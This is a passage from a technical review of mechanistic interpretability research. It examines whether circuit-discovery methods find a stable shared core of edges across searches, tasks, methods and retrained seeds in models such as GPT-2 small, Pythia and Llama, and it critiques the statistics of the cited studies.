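They also repeated the search 20 times, with and without the penalty, and tested three other discovery methods. With EAP, changing only the names in the IOI prompts changed the circuit. The table shows the IOI results for the other methods. For ACDC, they changed only the order in which it tests heads within a layer.

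| Search | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Edges in any circuit | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained masks, new random starts | 987 | 20 | 6,560 | 99.95% |
| Trained masks, overlap penalty | 929 | 11 | 7,382 | 99.6% |
| ACDC, resampling | 353 | 174 | 608 | 90.8% |
| ACDC, zero ablation | 2,195 | 302 | 6,951 | 87.5% |
| Edge pruning, task loss only | 320 | 35 | 644 | 98.7% |
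| Edge pruning, full output | 499 | 226 | 787 | 97.0% |

The two edge pruning rows suggest one reason why so many circuits work. Nearly half of the average circuit was common to every run when the masks had to reproduce the network's probabilities for the whole vocabulary, but only about a ninth was when they just had to get the task right. More circuits can meet the looser requirement, and a larger set of circuits usually has less in common.

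Chen and colleagues conclude from the small intersections that the circuits do not converge on a common core. A small core after 20 runs is weak evidence for this, because a strict core can only shrink as runs are added. The 11 shared edges are also far more than expected by chance, and they achieved over 90% accuracy by themselves.

Removing the circuits also suggests that they are not independent. When Chen and colleagues removed either of the two low-overlap circuits from the full network, accuracy fell to about 46%, although an independent second circuit should have kept working. Some of the 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, as s is in the first example, or the edges left in the network may interfere.

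### A circuit with three edges

Chen and colleagues then searched within the 11 shared edges and found a three-edge circuit with 86.7% accuracy. Its edges run from the token vector to the first MLP block, from that block to the value input of head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and from that head to the output.

Removing any one of the three edges from the full network left accuracy at 99.8% or higher, while removing any two reduced it to about 31%. The chain alone can't explain this pattern, because removing one edge already breaks the chain. The edges must also affect the answer through other routes.

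Chen and colleagues next barred the search from using any of the three edges. They found no circuit with over 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. When they searched separately for each of the two orders in which the names can appear, they found small circuits that worked well. This is evidence that the test is not monotonic in GPT-2 small. Without the three edges, the full network is right on only 31% of prompts, so it must do badly on at least one name order. A much smaller circuit built from the same remaining edges does well on that order, so some of the edges outside that circuit must interfere with it.

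The three-edge circuit may also get its answers differently from the full network. It has no edges into the head's query or key, so the head should attend equally to all earlier tokens. Wang and colleagues found that this head normally attends to the right name and lowers that name's score. With equal attention, it would lower the repeated name's score about twice as much as the right name's, leaving the right name ahead. This explanation is untested, but it shows how a circuit can be sufficient under zero ablation without describing what the network normally does.

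### Must low-overlap circuits exist?

Chen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect several circuits. Suppose four edges add 1.0, 2.0, 1.4 and 1.6 to the logit difference. The first two together add 3.0, and so do the last two, so two circuits that share no edges have the same effect. They argue that such coincidences become unavoidable when there are enough possible circuits.

1. They assume linearity, meaning that each edge adds a fixed amount to the outputs on a given prompt, whichever other edges are present. A circuit's effect is then the sum of its edges' contributions.
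2. They divide the range of possible effects into boxes of width δ. For circuits of s edges, where each edge contributes at most B to any of D outputs, there are at most (⌈2sB/δ⌉ + 1)^D boxes. If there are more circuits than boxes, at least two circuits share a box and have nearly the same effect.
3. If a box contains enough circuits, they can't all overlap heavily, so some pair has low overlap.
4. They assume that the full network prefers its top answer by a margin of at least γ on every prompt. A circuit whose logits are all within γ/2 of the network's then gives the same answer.

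The second and third steps find two circuits that resemble each other, but the fourth step works only if they also resemble the full network. Chen and colleagues assume this resemblance to the full network instead of deriving it from the first three steps. Without that assumption, both circuits could be wrong in the same way.

The counting argument also fails when there are many outputs. The proof counts one edge for each head and MLP block, which gives GPT-2 small 156 edges and 2¹⁵⁶ possible circuits, or about 9 × 10⁴⁶. Even if each output could fall into only ten intervals, 47 outputs would give 10⁴⁷ boxes, more than the number of circuits. With one output per prompt, the argument would therefore guarantee nothing for a dataset of 100 prompts. The graph with 32,491 edges has far more circuits, but two circuits that share a box can still overlap heavily.

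Linearity is also a strong assumption. Syed and colleagues found that linear estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the true effects of single edges on one task, and Chen and colleagues remove about 97% of edges at once to form their circuits. The theorem describes conditions under which low-overlap circuits would exist, but the experiments are better evidence that GPT-2 small has them.

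### Noise, alternative circuits and backup heads

A network can also compensate for damage, and Chen and colleagues describe two earlier examples. Wang and colleagues found backup heads that contribute little to IOI until a researcher ablates the heads that normally copy the right name. Later researchers reported a "hydra effect", in which another component takes over after an important head or layer is ablated.

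Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backups because they are already active in normal operation. Their sufficiency tests can't establish this, since setting everything outside a circuit to zero could itself activate a backup. Showing that both circuits are normally active would require measuring what each contributes in the intact network.

Low overlap between circuits can therefore have at least three sources, which call for different checks.

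| Source | What happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction noise | Searches keep useless edges, or make different choices because their scores vary | Use more prompts and prune each circuit further |
| Several minimal circuits | Different sets of edges pass the same test | Confirm that each circuit passes and that no smaller part of it does |
| Redundancy in the network | The intact network can lose either of two routes without harm | Ablate each route alone in the full network, then both |

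A network can have several minimal circuits without being redundant. Suppose edges a and b each add 2 to the logit difference, and nothing else contributes. Then {a} and {b} each pass a test of accuracy. But the full network uses both edges, and removing either one halves its logit difference. Only {a, b} passes a test that requires the full logit difference.

Redundancy can also be mistaken for noise. If two heads can replace each other, a tiny random change in the scores determines which one ACDC removes. Drawing more prompts might make the search keep the same head every time, but the other head could still do the job.

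### Do the different circuits make the same mistakes?

If circuits with different edges perform the same computation, they should usually succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two studies reach opposite conclusions on whether they do.

Makou and colleagues used ACDC to extract 75 circuits from five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a token from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence, using either common or rare tokens. Circuits for different token-frequency bands had different edges, but the edges specific to one band also helped on the others. Repeated extractions within a band also produced varying circuits, but their answers matched in correctness on 78 to 93% of prompts. They conclude that the searches sample from a class of interchangeable circuits, whose shared core recovers nearly all of their performance in the models above 70 million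 parameters.

Mahale compared circuits for indirect object identification (IOI) that came from thousands of different specifications. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60% of prompts, but their Cohen's kappa was only 0.015, which means they agreed barely more often than expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

Kappa measures agreement beyond what would occur if the circuits' errors were unrelated:

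κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. If both circuits have accuracy a, then p_e = a² + (1 − a)², since they can agree by both being right or both being wrong.

| Accuracy of both circuits | Agreement expected by chance | Errors per circuit in 1,000 prompts | Shared errors expected by chance |
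|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 50.0% | 490 | 240 |
| 75% | 62.5% | 250 | 63 |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 98.0% | 10 | 0.1 |

High accuracy alone produces high agreement. Circuits with unrelated errors would agree on 78% of prompts if both were about 87% accurate, and on 93% if both were about 96% accurate. So the agreement that Makou and colleagues report is by itself weak evidence that their circuits compute the same thing.

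Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but it is unreliable when errors are rare. Suppose two circuits are each right on 95 of 100 prompts. Kappa is −0.05 if they share none of their five errors, 0.16 if they share one, and 0.37 if they share two. If one circuit is always right and the other is right on 95% of prompts, kappa is 0 even though they agree on 95% of prompts. Kappa is undefined for two circuits that are always right, like Chen and colleagues' pair.

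Mahale's low kappa has a different weakness for the smallest circuits. Average accuracy ranged from 51% to 95%, depending on circuit size, and kappa stayed between 0.016 and 0.047 at every size. A circuit with 51% accuracy barely beats guessing between the two names, so its errors are weak evidence about whether working circuits are interchangeable. At 95%, there are few errors to compare. The low kappa is more informative for circuits between these extremes, which do part of the task and appear to fail on different prompts.

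The comparison also requires every circuit to be graded on the same prompts. Mahale's sampling seeds determine which prompts are used, and the paper does not describe a common test set. If his analysis paired results from different prompts, kappa would be close to zero no matter how similar the circuits were.

The two studies also compare very different collections of circuits. Makou and colleagues repeated one discovery method, while Mahale also varied the ablation, the metric and the circuit size, and included many circuits that could not do the task. Finding interchangeable circuits in the first collection therefore doesn't contradict finding large functional differences in the second.

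Makou and colleagues also have better evidence than raw agreement, because they swapped internal representations between prompts from different frequency bands and found them interchangeable. As a control, they trained small transformers to follow either of two rules, depending on a cue, and their tests detected the difference between the circuits. Their transfer test would probably miss an advantage smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so the circuits for different frequency bands could still differ slightly.

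A more direct test would compare equally faithful circuits on the same prompts, using each prompt's logit difference instead of only whether the answer was right. This could reveal differences between two circuits with perfect accuracy, for example if one gives the right name a much higher logit than the wrong name on prompts where the other gives it only a slightly higher one.

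## Could the shared core be an artifact of how the candidates were generated?

A shared core depends on how researchers generate the candidate circuits. An edge can appear in every circuit because of how the searches work, even if it plays no special part in the task. Important edges can also be missing from the core for similar reasons.

### Poor candidates and near-duplicates

Suppose every sufficient circuit for a task contains edge s. Nine searches return circuits that contain s, but a tenth stops too early and returns a circuit that lacks s and recovers only 20% of the network's performance. The strict core then omits s even though the task requires it, while the majority core keeps it. Researchers should therefore exclude insufficient candidates before counting edges.

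Such a filter can make the collection less varied, though. When Makou and colleagues compared circuits of equal size in five Pythia models, ACDC's circuits averaged 42 to 96% accuracy, depending on the model, while EAP-IG's averaged only 2 to 24%. With a minimum accuracy of 40%, the core would come almost entirely from ACDC's circuits.

Near-duplicate candidates can make a core too large. Suppose eight variants of EAP all return {1, 2, 3, 4}, while ACDC returns {1, 2, 5, 6} and edge pruning returns {1, 2, 7, 8}. Edges 3 and 4 appear in eight of the ten circuits, so the majority core is {1, 2, 3, 4}. If each family of methods counts once instead, edges 3 and 4 appear in only one of the three, and the majority core is {1, 2}.

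The same problem arises with repeated runs of one method. If the correlation between any two of B runs in whether they select an edge is ρ, the edge's inclusion frequency is only as precise as it would be with

B / (1 + (B − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 25 runs and a correlation of 0.5, that is 25/13, or about two. Pruning one graph at nested thresholds is an extreme case, because every candidate reuses the same scores.

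### Errors that several methods share

Giving each method one vote doesn't help if the methods make the same mistakes. EAP and EAP-IG, for example, both rely on slopes at a few points. Suppose that as an edge's activation moves from its corrupted value to its clean one, the metric stays at 0 for the first 85% of the way, rises to 2 by the 95% point and then stays there. EAP measures the slope at the clean end, where it is 0. EAP-IG with five evenly spaced points also finds a slope of 0 at each one. Both therefore score the edge 0, although patching it changes the metric by 2.

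ACDC would catch this error because it actually patches the edge, but it can share a different error with EAP if both use the same corrupted prompts. Suppose a component outputs 0 on normal IOI sentences and 1 on sentences with three different names, and each unit of its output lowers the logit difference by 0.4. Patching in its value from a three-name sentence lowers the logit difference by 0.4, so both methods may keep the edge even though it carries no signal on the sentences that define the task.

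Methods can also agree because they all use the same prompt template. If the correct name always comes first, an edge that adds 1.0 to the logit of the first name helps on every prompt, though it would hurt by the same amount if the correct name came second. Even a method that uses no patching could select this edge if it were given only prompts where the correct name comes first.

Makou and colleagues may have found an artifact of the corruption method. The edges that ACDC selected for only one token-frequency band improved accuracy slightly more on that band than on others, by 0.016 to 0.029. Under zero ablation, the difference was at most 0.012 and reversed in two models. Makou and colleagues attribute the original difference to resampling. But zero ablation also reduced the three largest models' accuracy to near chance, which leaves little room for a difference.

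### When is agreement between methods evidence?

Agreement between methods is good evidence that an edge matters if the methods go wrong for different reasons. Suppose three methods each return 200 edges in GPT-2 small, made up of the 100 that matter and 100 false ones. If each method's false edges are independent and spread evenly over the 32,391 edges that do not matter, the expected number common to all three circuits is 100³/32,391², or about 0.001. If a shared flaw puts the same 30 false edges in every circuit, all 30 enter the core, and adding more methods with that flaw will not remove them.

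This argument holds only if the methods estimate the same effect, each is reasonably accurate by itself, and their errors come from different sources. Meeting the last condition is harder than using different algorithms. ACDC and EAP-IG score edges differently but usually share a corruption and a dataset. ACC++ uses no patching, so it is more independent of both, though it can still be run on the same prompts.

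The choice of method can affect a circuit more than the choice of task does. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compares circuits from EAP-IG with circuits from relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary slope with a modified backward signal designed to preserve the total attribution from layer to layer. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an average Jaccard overlap of 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

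Some of this disagreement may come from the methods measuring different things. Li and Subramani's version of RelP takes its slope at the corrupted input, to approximate the effect of restoring clean values, while EAP-IG averages slopes along the path between the clean and corrupted inputs. But this difference can't explain why EAP-IG's circuits for unrelated tasks are so similar.

### Components that matter for every task

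One explanation is that some components matter for nearly everything the network does. If every task needs a component, any unbiased method will include it in each task's core. The component belongs there because the task depends on it, but it doesn't help explain how the network does that task in particular.

Li and Subramani tested this with five models of 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard versions of a science exam. For each task, they built the circuit in three steps.

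1. They scored every component separately on each of 1,000 prompts.
2. They kept the highest-scoring 10% for each prompt.
3. They defined the task's circuit as the components that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits.

These task circuits are therefore essentially majority cores over prompts. Li and Subramani built one set from attention heads and MLP blocks, and another from individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They measured consistency as the share of each prompt's circuit that is also in the task circuit.

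They then set the task circuit's activations to zero and measured accuracy on 200 new prompts. Necessity compares this with removing an equally large random set from outside the circuit:

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact network.

The specificity gap is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is removed, minus the average accuracy it loses when each of the other five tasks' circuits is removed instead. If removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and removing the other circuits lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points.

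| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median consistency | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Mean necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Specificity gap, zero ablation | 0.7 points | 5.4 points | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Specificity gap, mean ablation | 1.6 points | 6.9 points | 36.1 points | 30.7 points |

The circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent across prompts but barely specific to their tasks. With EAP-IG, removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task almost as much as removing the task's own circuit. The gap was larger with RelP, but only because of the two Gemma models, which had gaps of about 13 points each. The other three models had gaps close to zero. The neuron circuits were much more specific, but little of each prompt's circuit recurred across prompts. Requiring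 neurons to appear in 85% of the prompts instead of half left almost no neurons.

MLP blocks probably account for much of the low specificity. They made up at least 93% of the EAP-IG circuits in the Gemma models. In Llama-3.2-3B, the EAP-IG circuits for addition contained all 28 of the model's MLP blocks on average. Removing that many blocks would probably break the model on any task, which may hide differences between tasks and partly explain why the gap was only 0.7 points. A properly matched random control is also impossible, because no MLP blocks are left outside the addition circuit. These problems weaken the necessity score for such circuits more than they weaken the finding that tasks share components.

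A second experiment used smaller circuits, made only of components that appeared on every prompt. Li and Subramani split each pair of task circuits into a shared core and the parts found in only one of them. Removing the shared core did the most damage on every task except addition. Removing the parts found in only one task's circuit usually harmed other tasks at least as much as that task. But when the parts found only in addition's circuit were removed, addition lost 95% of its accuracy and the other tasks lost 25%, so comparing tasks can find task-specific components when they exist.

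Seventeen components of Llama-3.2-3B, fourteen MLP blocks and three attention heads, belonged to the EAP-IG circuits for all six tasks. One of the heads was an attention sink, which directs most of its attention to the start of the text, where there is little information about the task. The other two attended to relevant tokens whatever the task was. Li and Subramani suggest that a network may reuse general operations because this helps it generalise. That would make the shared components worth studying in themselves, but a core made of them would still be a poor explanation of addition.

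A core can also miss the part of the mechanism that varies between prompts. In Gemma-2-2B, Li and Subramani built circuits from the features of a sparse autoencoder, a model that learns to re-express a network's activations as a small number of active features. On IOI, 256 features appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits, but removing them left accuracy at 100%. Removing each prompt's own top features greatly lowered the probability of the right name. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between prompts. The second test removed several times as many features, which could explain some of the larger effect, but the first test still shows that the task didn't require this core.

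### A canonical core of probe features?

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* that circuits for the same concept share a core even when they differ from prompt to prompt. They studied linear probes, which are simple classifiers that detect a concept from a network's internal activations. Their attribution graphs trace which features contribute to a probe's score instead of to the next token. They built these graphs for toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B.

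The graphs differed between prompts, but the features that best predicted the probe's score appeared 6 to 21 times more often than a random feature. Palit and colleagues take this as evidence of a "canonical mechanistic core beneath surface variation". They present it as qualifying Chen and colleagues' finding that very different circuits can do the same task.

A random feature is a weak baseline, because a few features may be common in almost any text. Suppose 1,000 features appear at least once across 100 graphs. Fifty are generic and appear in 80 graphs each, and the other 950 appear in three graphs each. The average feature then appears in (50 × 80 + 950 × 3)/1,000 = 6.85 graphs. A generic feature that has nothing to do with the concept would still appear in almost 12 times as many graphs as the average feature, which is well within the reported range.

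The selection of features also favours common ones. Palit and colleagues started with the most strongly activated features and recorded whether each was present in each of 100 graphs. They then used ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients towards zero, to predict the probe's score. With a single unscaled feature that is present in a fraction p of n graphs, ridge regression multiplies the ordinary coefficient by

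np(1 − p) / (np(1 − p) + α),

where α sets the strength of the shrinkage. They used α = 10. A feature present in half of the 100 graphs keeps 71% of its coefficient, and one present in a single graph keeps only 9%. With many features the exact numbers would differ, but rare features would still tend to rank lower. Palit and colleagues don't describe a separate set of prompts for measuring how often the selected features recur.

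In their own examples, the most informative feature for sentiment appeared in 87 of 100 graphs but fired almost equally on positive and negative film reviews. They conclude that it detects the kind of text rather than the sentiment. Elsewhere they describe the same feature as a detector of expletives and slurs in the toxicity circuit, so its role is unclear. By contrast, some of the predictive truthfulness features appeared in only 14 to 21 of 100 graphs, so they would fall far short of entering a majority core.

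One comparison in the study does exclude features that are common in all text. A reasoning feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts and in none of the graphs for simple factual recall. But the feature responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", and the two kinds of prompt came from different question datasets. It may therefore respond to a style of question rather than to reasoning.

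Palit and colleagues also ablated the features found only in the toxicity probe's graphs, which cut the probe's score from 102.5 to 41.3 without changing the next token. This is good evidence that some of those features cause the probe's score. But the ablation doesn't test the core, because it removed about 190 features per prompt and not just the recurring ones. A better test would select features on half of the prompts and measure their frequency on the other half. It would also compare them with features from the same layers that are equally common in unrelated text, and then ablate the core alone.

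### Controls for an artificial core

Each of these controls addresses a different way in which a core could be misleading.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the procedure on an untrained network | The core comes from the architecture or the method alone | Components that training made important for every task |
| Predict the circuit found by a method left out of the core | The core reflects a quirk of the other methods | Errors that all the methods share |
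| Compare the core with those of other tasks | The core consists of generic components | Effects of one prompt template |
| Use a task whose mechanism is known | The procedure can't tell different mechanisms apart | Whether it works as well in a larger network |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes the case for the first control. Its title refers to a neuroscience study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it pictures of people in social situations. Standard analyses found regions that seemed to predict social emotions. The paper warns that interpretability methods, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of randomly initialised networks, and argues for testing each finding against explicit alternative hypotheses.

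Stability across prompt samples does little to rule out this problem. Each edge in an untrained network still has a fixed average effect μ(e), and the error in estimating it still shrinks as σ/√n. With enough prompts, every search would return nearly the same 200 edges, giving a strict core of almost 200 edges in a network that can't do the task. Such stability therefore shows that the estimates are precise, but not that the network has learned a mechanism.

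For this control, researchers would run the whole procedure on an untrained copy of the network and compare core sizes and inclusion frequencies. Comparing normalised faithfulness wouldn't be meaningful, because an untrained network scores about the same on clean and corrupted prompts, which puts the denominator near zero. The control also can't detect generic components that arise during training, so a trained network on a task it hasn't learned would be a closer comparison. Makou and colleagues had such a case, a reversed copying task with 0% accuracy, but they didn't extract a circuit because there was no learned behaviour to explain.

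### Predicting the circuit of a held-out method

A researcher can test whether a core depends on particular methods by computing it without one method and checking how much of it that method finds. Suppose there are 60 core edges and 300 contingent edges. If the held-out method's circuit contains 45 of the core edges (75%) and 60 of the contingent ones (20%), then agreement among the other methods helps predict which edges the held-out method finds. Contingent edges are a better baseline than random edges, which are too easy to beat because a 200-edge circuit in GPT-2 small contains a given random edge only 0.6% of the time.

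Makou and colleagues came close to this test by ranking the edges in ACDC's circuits with EAP-IG. Depending on the model, 59 to 84% of the edges that ACDC selected for only one frequency condition fell outside EAP-IG's selection of the same size. The edges that ACDC selected in all five conditions ranked higher. Agreement across ACDC circuits therefore predicted which edges another method would rank highly, even though the overlap between the two methods' circuits was only 0.28 to 0.60. This suggests that the core isn't just a result of the order in which ACDC tests edges. However, the two methods used the same corrupted prompts, and generic components could rank highly under both.

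### Tasks with a known mechanism

Researchers already know a good deal about how language models copy repeated sequences, the task Makou and colleagues used. A previous-token head records which token came before each position. An induction head then uses this record to find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If the core describes the copying mechanism, it should contain these heads.

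The edges shared by all five conditions involved every induction head that Makou and colleagues identified in Pythia-1B, and seven of eight in Pythia-410M. Previous-token heads were also overrepresented, while attention sinks were underrepresented. This core is therefore more than a set of generic components like the ones in Llama-3.2-3B. However, induction heads may be useful in many other tasks, so this core would have to be compared with the cores for those tasks to show how specific it is.

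Makou and colleagues also built a task with two known routes to the answer. A cue at the start of the prompt determines which of two rules applies. Under one rule, the network must find an earlier occurrence of a token and copy what followed it. Under the other, it must ignore the rest of the context and answer from a fixed table memorised in training. Two prompts that differ only in the cue can have different right answers.

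They trained ten small transformers with four layers and four heads per layer, and seven learned both rules. Before searching for circuits, they checked whether the two rules used different parts of each network. In six of the seven, removing the attention heads after the first layer impaired copying but preserved the memorised answers, while removing the MLP blocks in the same layers did the reverse. The main test used only those six networks and followed the same ACDC procedure as the study of frequency bands.

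| Measure, averaged over six networks | Result |
|---|---|
| Overlap between circuits for the same route | 0.789 |
| Overlap between circuits for different routes | 0.211 |
| Overlap expected from circuit size alone | 0.141 |
| Transfer to new samples of the same route | 0.999 |
| Accuracy on the other route | 0.577 |
| Transfer efficiency between routes | −0.056 |

Transfer efficiency measures whether edges selected for only one condition also help on others. It divides the average improvement on the other conditions by the improvement on the edges' own condition. In Pythia-1.4B, such edges raised accuracy by 0.756 on their own frequency condition and 0.733 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency between the two routes was slightly below zero, so edges specific to one route did not help on the other. The accuracy of 0.577 is consistent with this, because guessing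 between the two rules' answers on each prompt would give about 0.5.

The control shows that the procedure can detect two different mechanisms, which makes its failure to find different mechanisms for common and rare tokens more convincing. The control also shows that circuits can share a core even if they work differently. The copying circuits had 73 to 91 edges and the memorisation circuits had 29 to 47. For typical circuits of 82 and 38 edges, an overlap of 0.211 means about 21 shared edges, because 21/(82 + 38 − 21) is about 0.21. Circuits of those sizes would share about 15 edges by chance. A researcher who pooled the two kinds of circuit could report a core of 21 edges, although copying and memorisation depend on different parts of the network.

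Transfer tests are therefore more informative than core size about whether circuits share a mechanism. But these six networks were an easy case, because one route relied mainly on attention and the other on MLP blocks. In a language model, two mechanisms might use the same heads and MLP blocks but send different signals through them, as Franco and colleagues found for different IOI templates. The two-route control doesn't show that the procedure would detect such a difference.

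## Does the core recur when the network is trained again from another seed?

Researchers can't compute a core across separately trained networks by counting how many circuits contain each numbered edge, because the head numbers are arbitrary. Head 5 in layer 3 of one network has no fixed counterpart in another, so researchers have to match components first.

If two copies of GPT-2 small differ only in the random order of the 12 heads in each layer, an edge between heads in two different layers has a 1 in 144 chance of having the same label in both copies. A circuit made of such edges could therefore have an overlap close to zero, even though the copies compute exactly the same thing. Edges between MLP blocks keep their labels because each layer has only one block, but a block may still have a different role after retraining.

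### Three ways to match components

One way to match heads is to compare their attention patterns. For a given prompt, a head's pattern is a table of how much each token attends to itself and to each earlier token. The rows and columns are the prompt's tokens, so we can directly compare tables from two networks that use the same tokenizer. The table shows where a head attends but not what it copies from there. In the IOI circuit, the heads that copy the right name and the heads that suppress it both attend to that name, so this method could pair a head with one that has the opposite effect.

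Another way to compare two networks is to run them on the same text and correlate their activations. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) did this over 100 million tokens for the neurons in five GPT-2 models trained from different seeds. A high correlation means that two neurons respond to the same inputs, though they may affect the output differently.

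Researchers can also match components by functional role. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) includes a head in its analysis of a role only if the head scores above 10% on a test for that role and ablating it reduces the logit difference. Once heads have roles, circuits from different networks can share edges again. If a previous-token head feeds an induction head in both networks, that connection belongs to the core even if the heads are numbered differently. The roles have to be narrow for a match to be informative, because any two circuits would match if the only role were "attention head".

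*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) lists five ways in which components of different networks can correspond: their function, their position in the network, when they develop in training, how they connect to other components, and which region of weight space they occupy.

### How much agreement comes from choosing the best match?

Matching by similarity usually means comparing a head with many candidates and keeping the highest score. Some candidate will score well by luck, even if none is a real counterpart. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, give a limit on the expected best score among M unrelated candidates:

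E[best] ≤ μ + Cσ√(log M),

where μ is the average similarity of unrelated pairs, σ measures how widely their scores vary, and C is a constant. They derived it for comparisons between whole layers, but the same reasoning applies to heads. The table assumes independent, normally distributed similarities with a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.10.

| Unrelated candidates | Expected best match |
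|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 8 (one layer with 8 heads) | 0.64 |
| 16 (one layer with 16 heads) | 0.68 |
| 64 (all heads in 8 such layers of 8) | 0.73 |

Averaging the best match over many retrained networks doesn't remove this inflation, because every score in the average went through the same selection.

The remedy is to repeat the selection where no real match exists and compare the results. Gröger and colleagues shuffle how inputs are paired between the two networks, then take the maximum again. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) applies the same shuffle to every layer, which preserves the relations between layers within each network.

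Gurnee and colleagues used a different baseline. They replaced the neurons of each layer with random mixtures of those neurons and found the best match among the mixtures. They then subtracted its correlation from that of the best real match to get the neuron's excess correlation. They called a neuron universal if its excess correlation, averaged over the other four models, was above 0.5. In one GPT-2 medium model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) passed, compared with 4.2% in GPT-2 small.

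These low figures concern individual neurons. Two layers could hold the same information, spread differently across their neurons, and still have no universal neurons, because the baseline would match as well as the neurons do.

Shuffling prompts has a different weakness, which is that it can miss heads that recur reliably. A previous-token head has the same attention pattern on every prompt of a given length, so shuffling barely changes its match score. Its excess over the shuffled baseline is therefore near zero, no matter how reliably such heads recur. A better baseline for such a head is its best match among the other heads in its own layer.

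### Attention heads in 1,210 retrained networks

Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran the largest study of this question for attention heads, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained small networks in 24 configurations, 50 times each, covering every combination of 2, 4 or 8 layers, 8 or 16 heads per layer, with or without MLP blocks, and two optimisers. They also trained GPT-2 small five times with each optimiser. They trained the small networks on 2 billion tokens of text and GPT-2 small on 9 billion.

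They measured the stability of each head in one network, the anchor, as follows.

1. On each of 100 prompts, compute the cosine similarity between the head's attention pattern and that of every head in the same layer of a retrained network.
2. Average each pair's similarity over the prompts.
3. Keep the highest average, which is the best match in that network.
4. Average the best matches over all the retrained networks.

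In a network with 8 layers of 8 heads, stability was about 1.0 in the first layer and fell to about 0.70 in the fifth. In the 8- and 12-layer architectures, the least stable layer was generally near the middle, between 40 and 80% of the way through. The gap between the most and least stable layers was wider in deeper networks. Allowing matches from any layer raised the scores slightly, as expected with more candidates, but the best match for most heads was still at a similar depth.

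Bali and colleagues report these best matches without subtracting a chance baseline, which makes 0.70 hard to interpret. They also found that heads within a layer resemble each other more in early and late layers than in middle ones. If all eight heads in a layer were nearly identical, each would have a stability near 1 without any particular counterpart. The lower stability in middle layers may therefore partly reflect their more varied heads. A best match of 0.70 in a varied layer could be better evidence of a counterpart than 0.90 in a uniform one.

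The similarity measure also depends on prompt length. Consider one head that attends only to the previous token and another that spreads its attention evenly over all tokens so far. The first token can attend only to itself, so both patterns agree there. On a prompt of n tokens, their cosine similarity is

√((1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) / n),

which is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50. Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and they attribute this to more variable interactions between tokens. But even these two quite different heads look similar on a short prompt, so part of the fall probably comes from the measure.

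Switching from the standard Adam optimiser to AdamW had a clearer effect. Unlike Adam, AdamW shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. It made heads substantially more stable in the 8- and 12-layer networks with MLP blocks and in all the networks without them, while prediction quality stayed nearly the same. The compared networks had the same number of heads, so a larger pool of candidates can't explain the gain. But AdamW could also have raised the score by making the heads within each layer more alike.

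Bali and colleagues tried AdamW because layers with larger query weights, which help determine where a head attends, tended to be less stable. The correlation between query weight size and stability was between −0.03 and −0.84 in the 8-layer architectures. The near-perfect correlations in 2-layer networks are uninformative, because a straight line fits any two points.

Two other findings have weaker support. The first is that unstable heads matter more in later layers. Within each layer, Bali and colleagues set each head's output to zero and correlated the resulting damage with the head's stability. They describe the correlations as small and somewhat noisy. With eight heads in a layer, a correlation has to exceed about 0.71 in size to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

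The second finding is that the residual stream is more stable than the heads that write to it. They measured the stability of the residual stream with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks arrange the same inputs relative to one another, and that of the heads with cosine similarity. A score of 0.9 on one scale doesn't necessarily mean more agreement than 0.7 on the other. CKA can also be well above zero for unrelated representations when a network is wide relative to the number of inputs, as Gröger and colleagues show. The finding is plausible, since networks with different heads can still make similar predictions, but confirming it would take a calibrated comparison.

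Bali and colleagues conclude that attention heads are universal to a degree that depends on depth, the optimiser and how distinctive a layer's heads are. Their evidence is weaker for conclusions about circuits, because they compared heads on general text and didn't extract a circuit for any task. A core could recur even if most heads do not.

### Roles that persist while heads change

Tigges and colleagues earlier followed circuits through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. At each checkpoint, they used EAP-IG to find the smallest circuit that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. A head keeps its number throughout a training run, so they could compare components directly by number across checkpoints.

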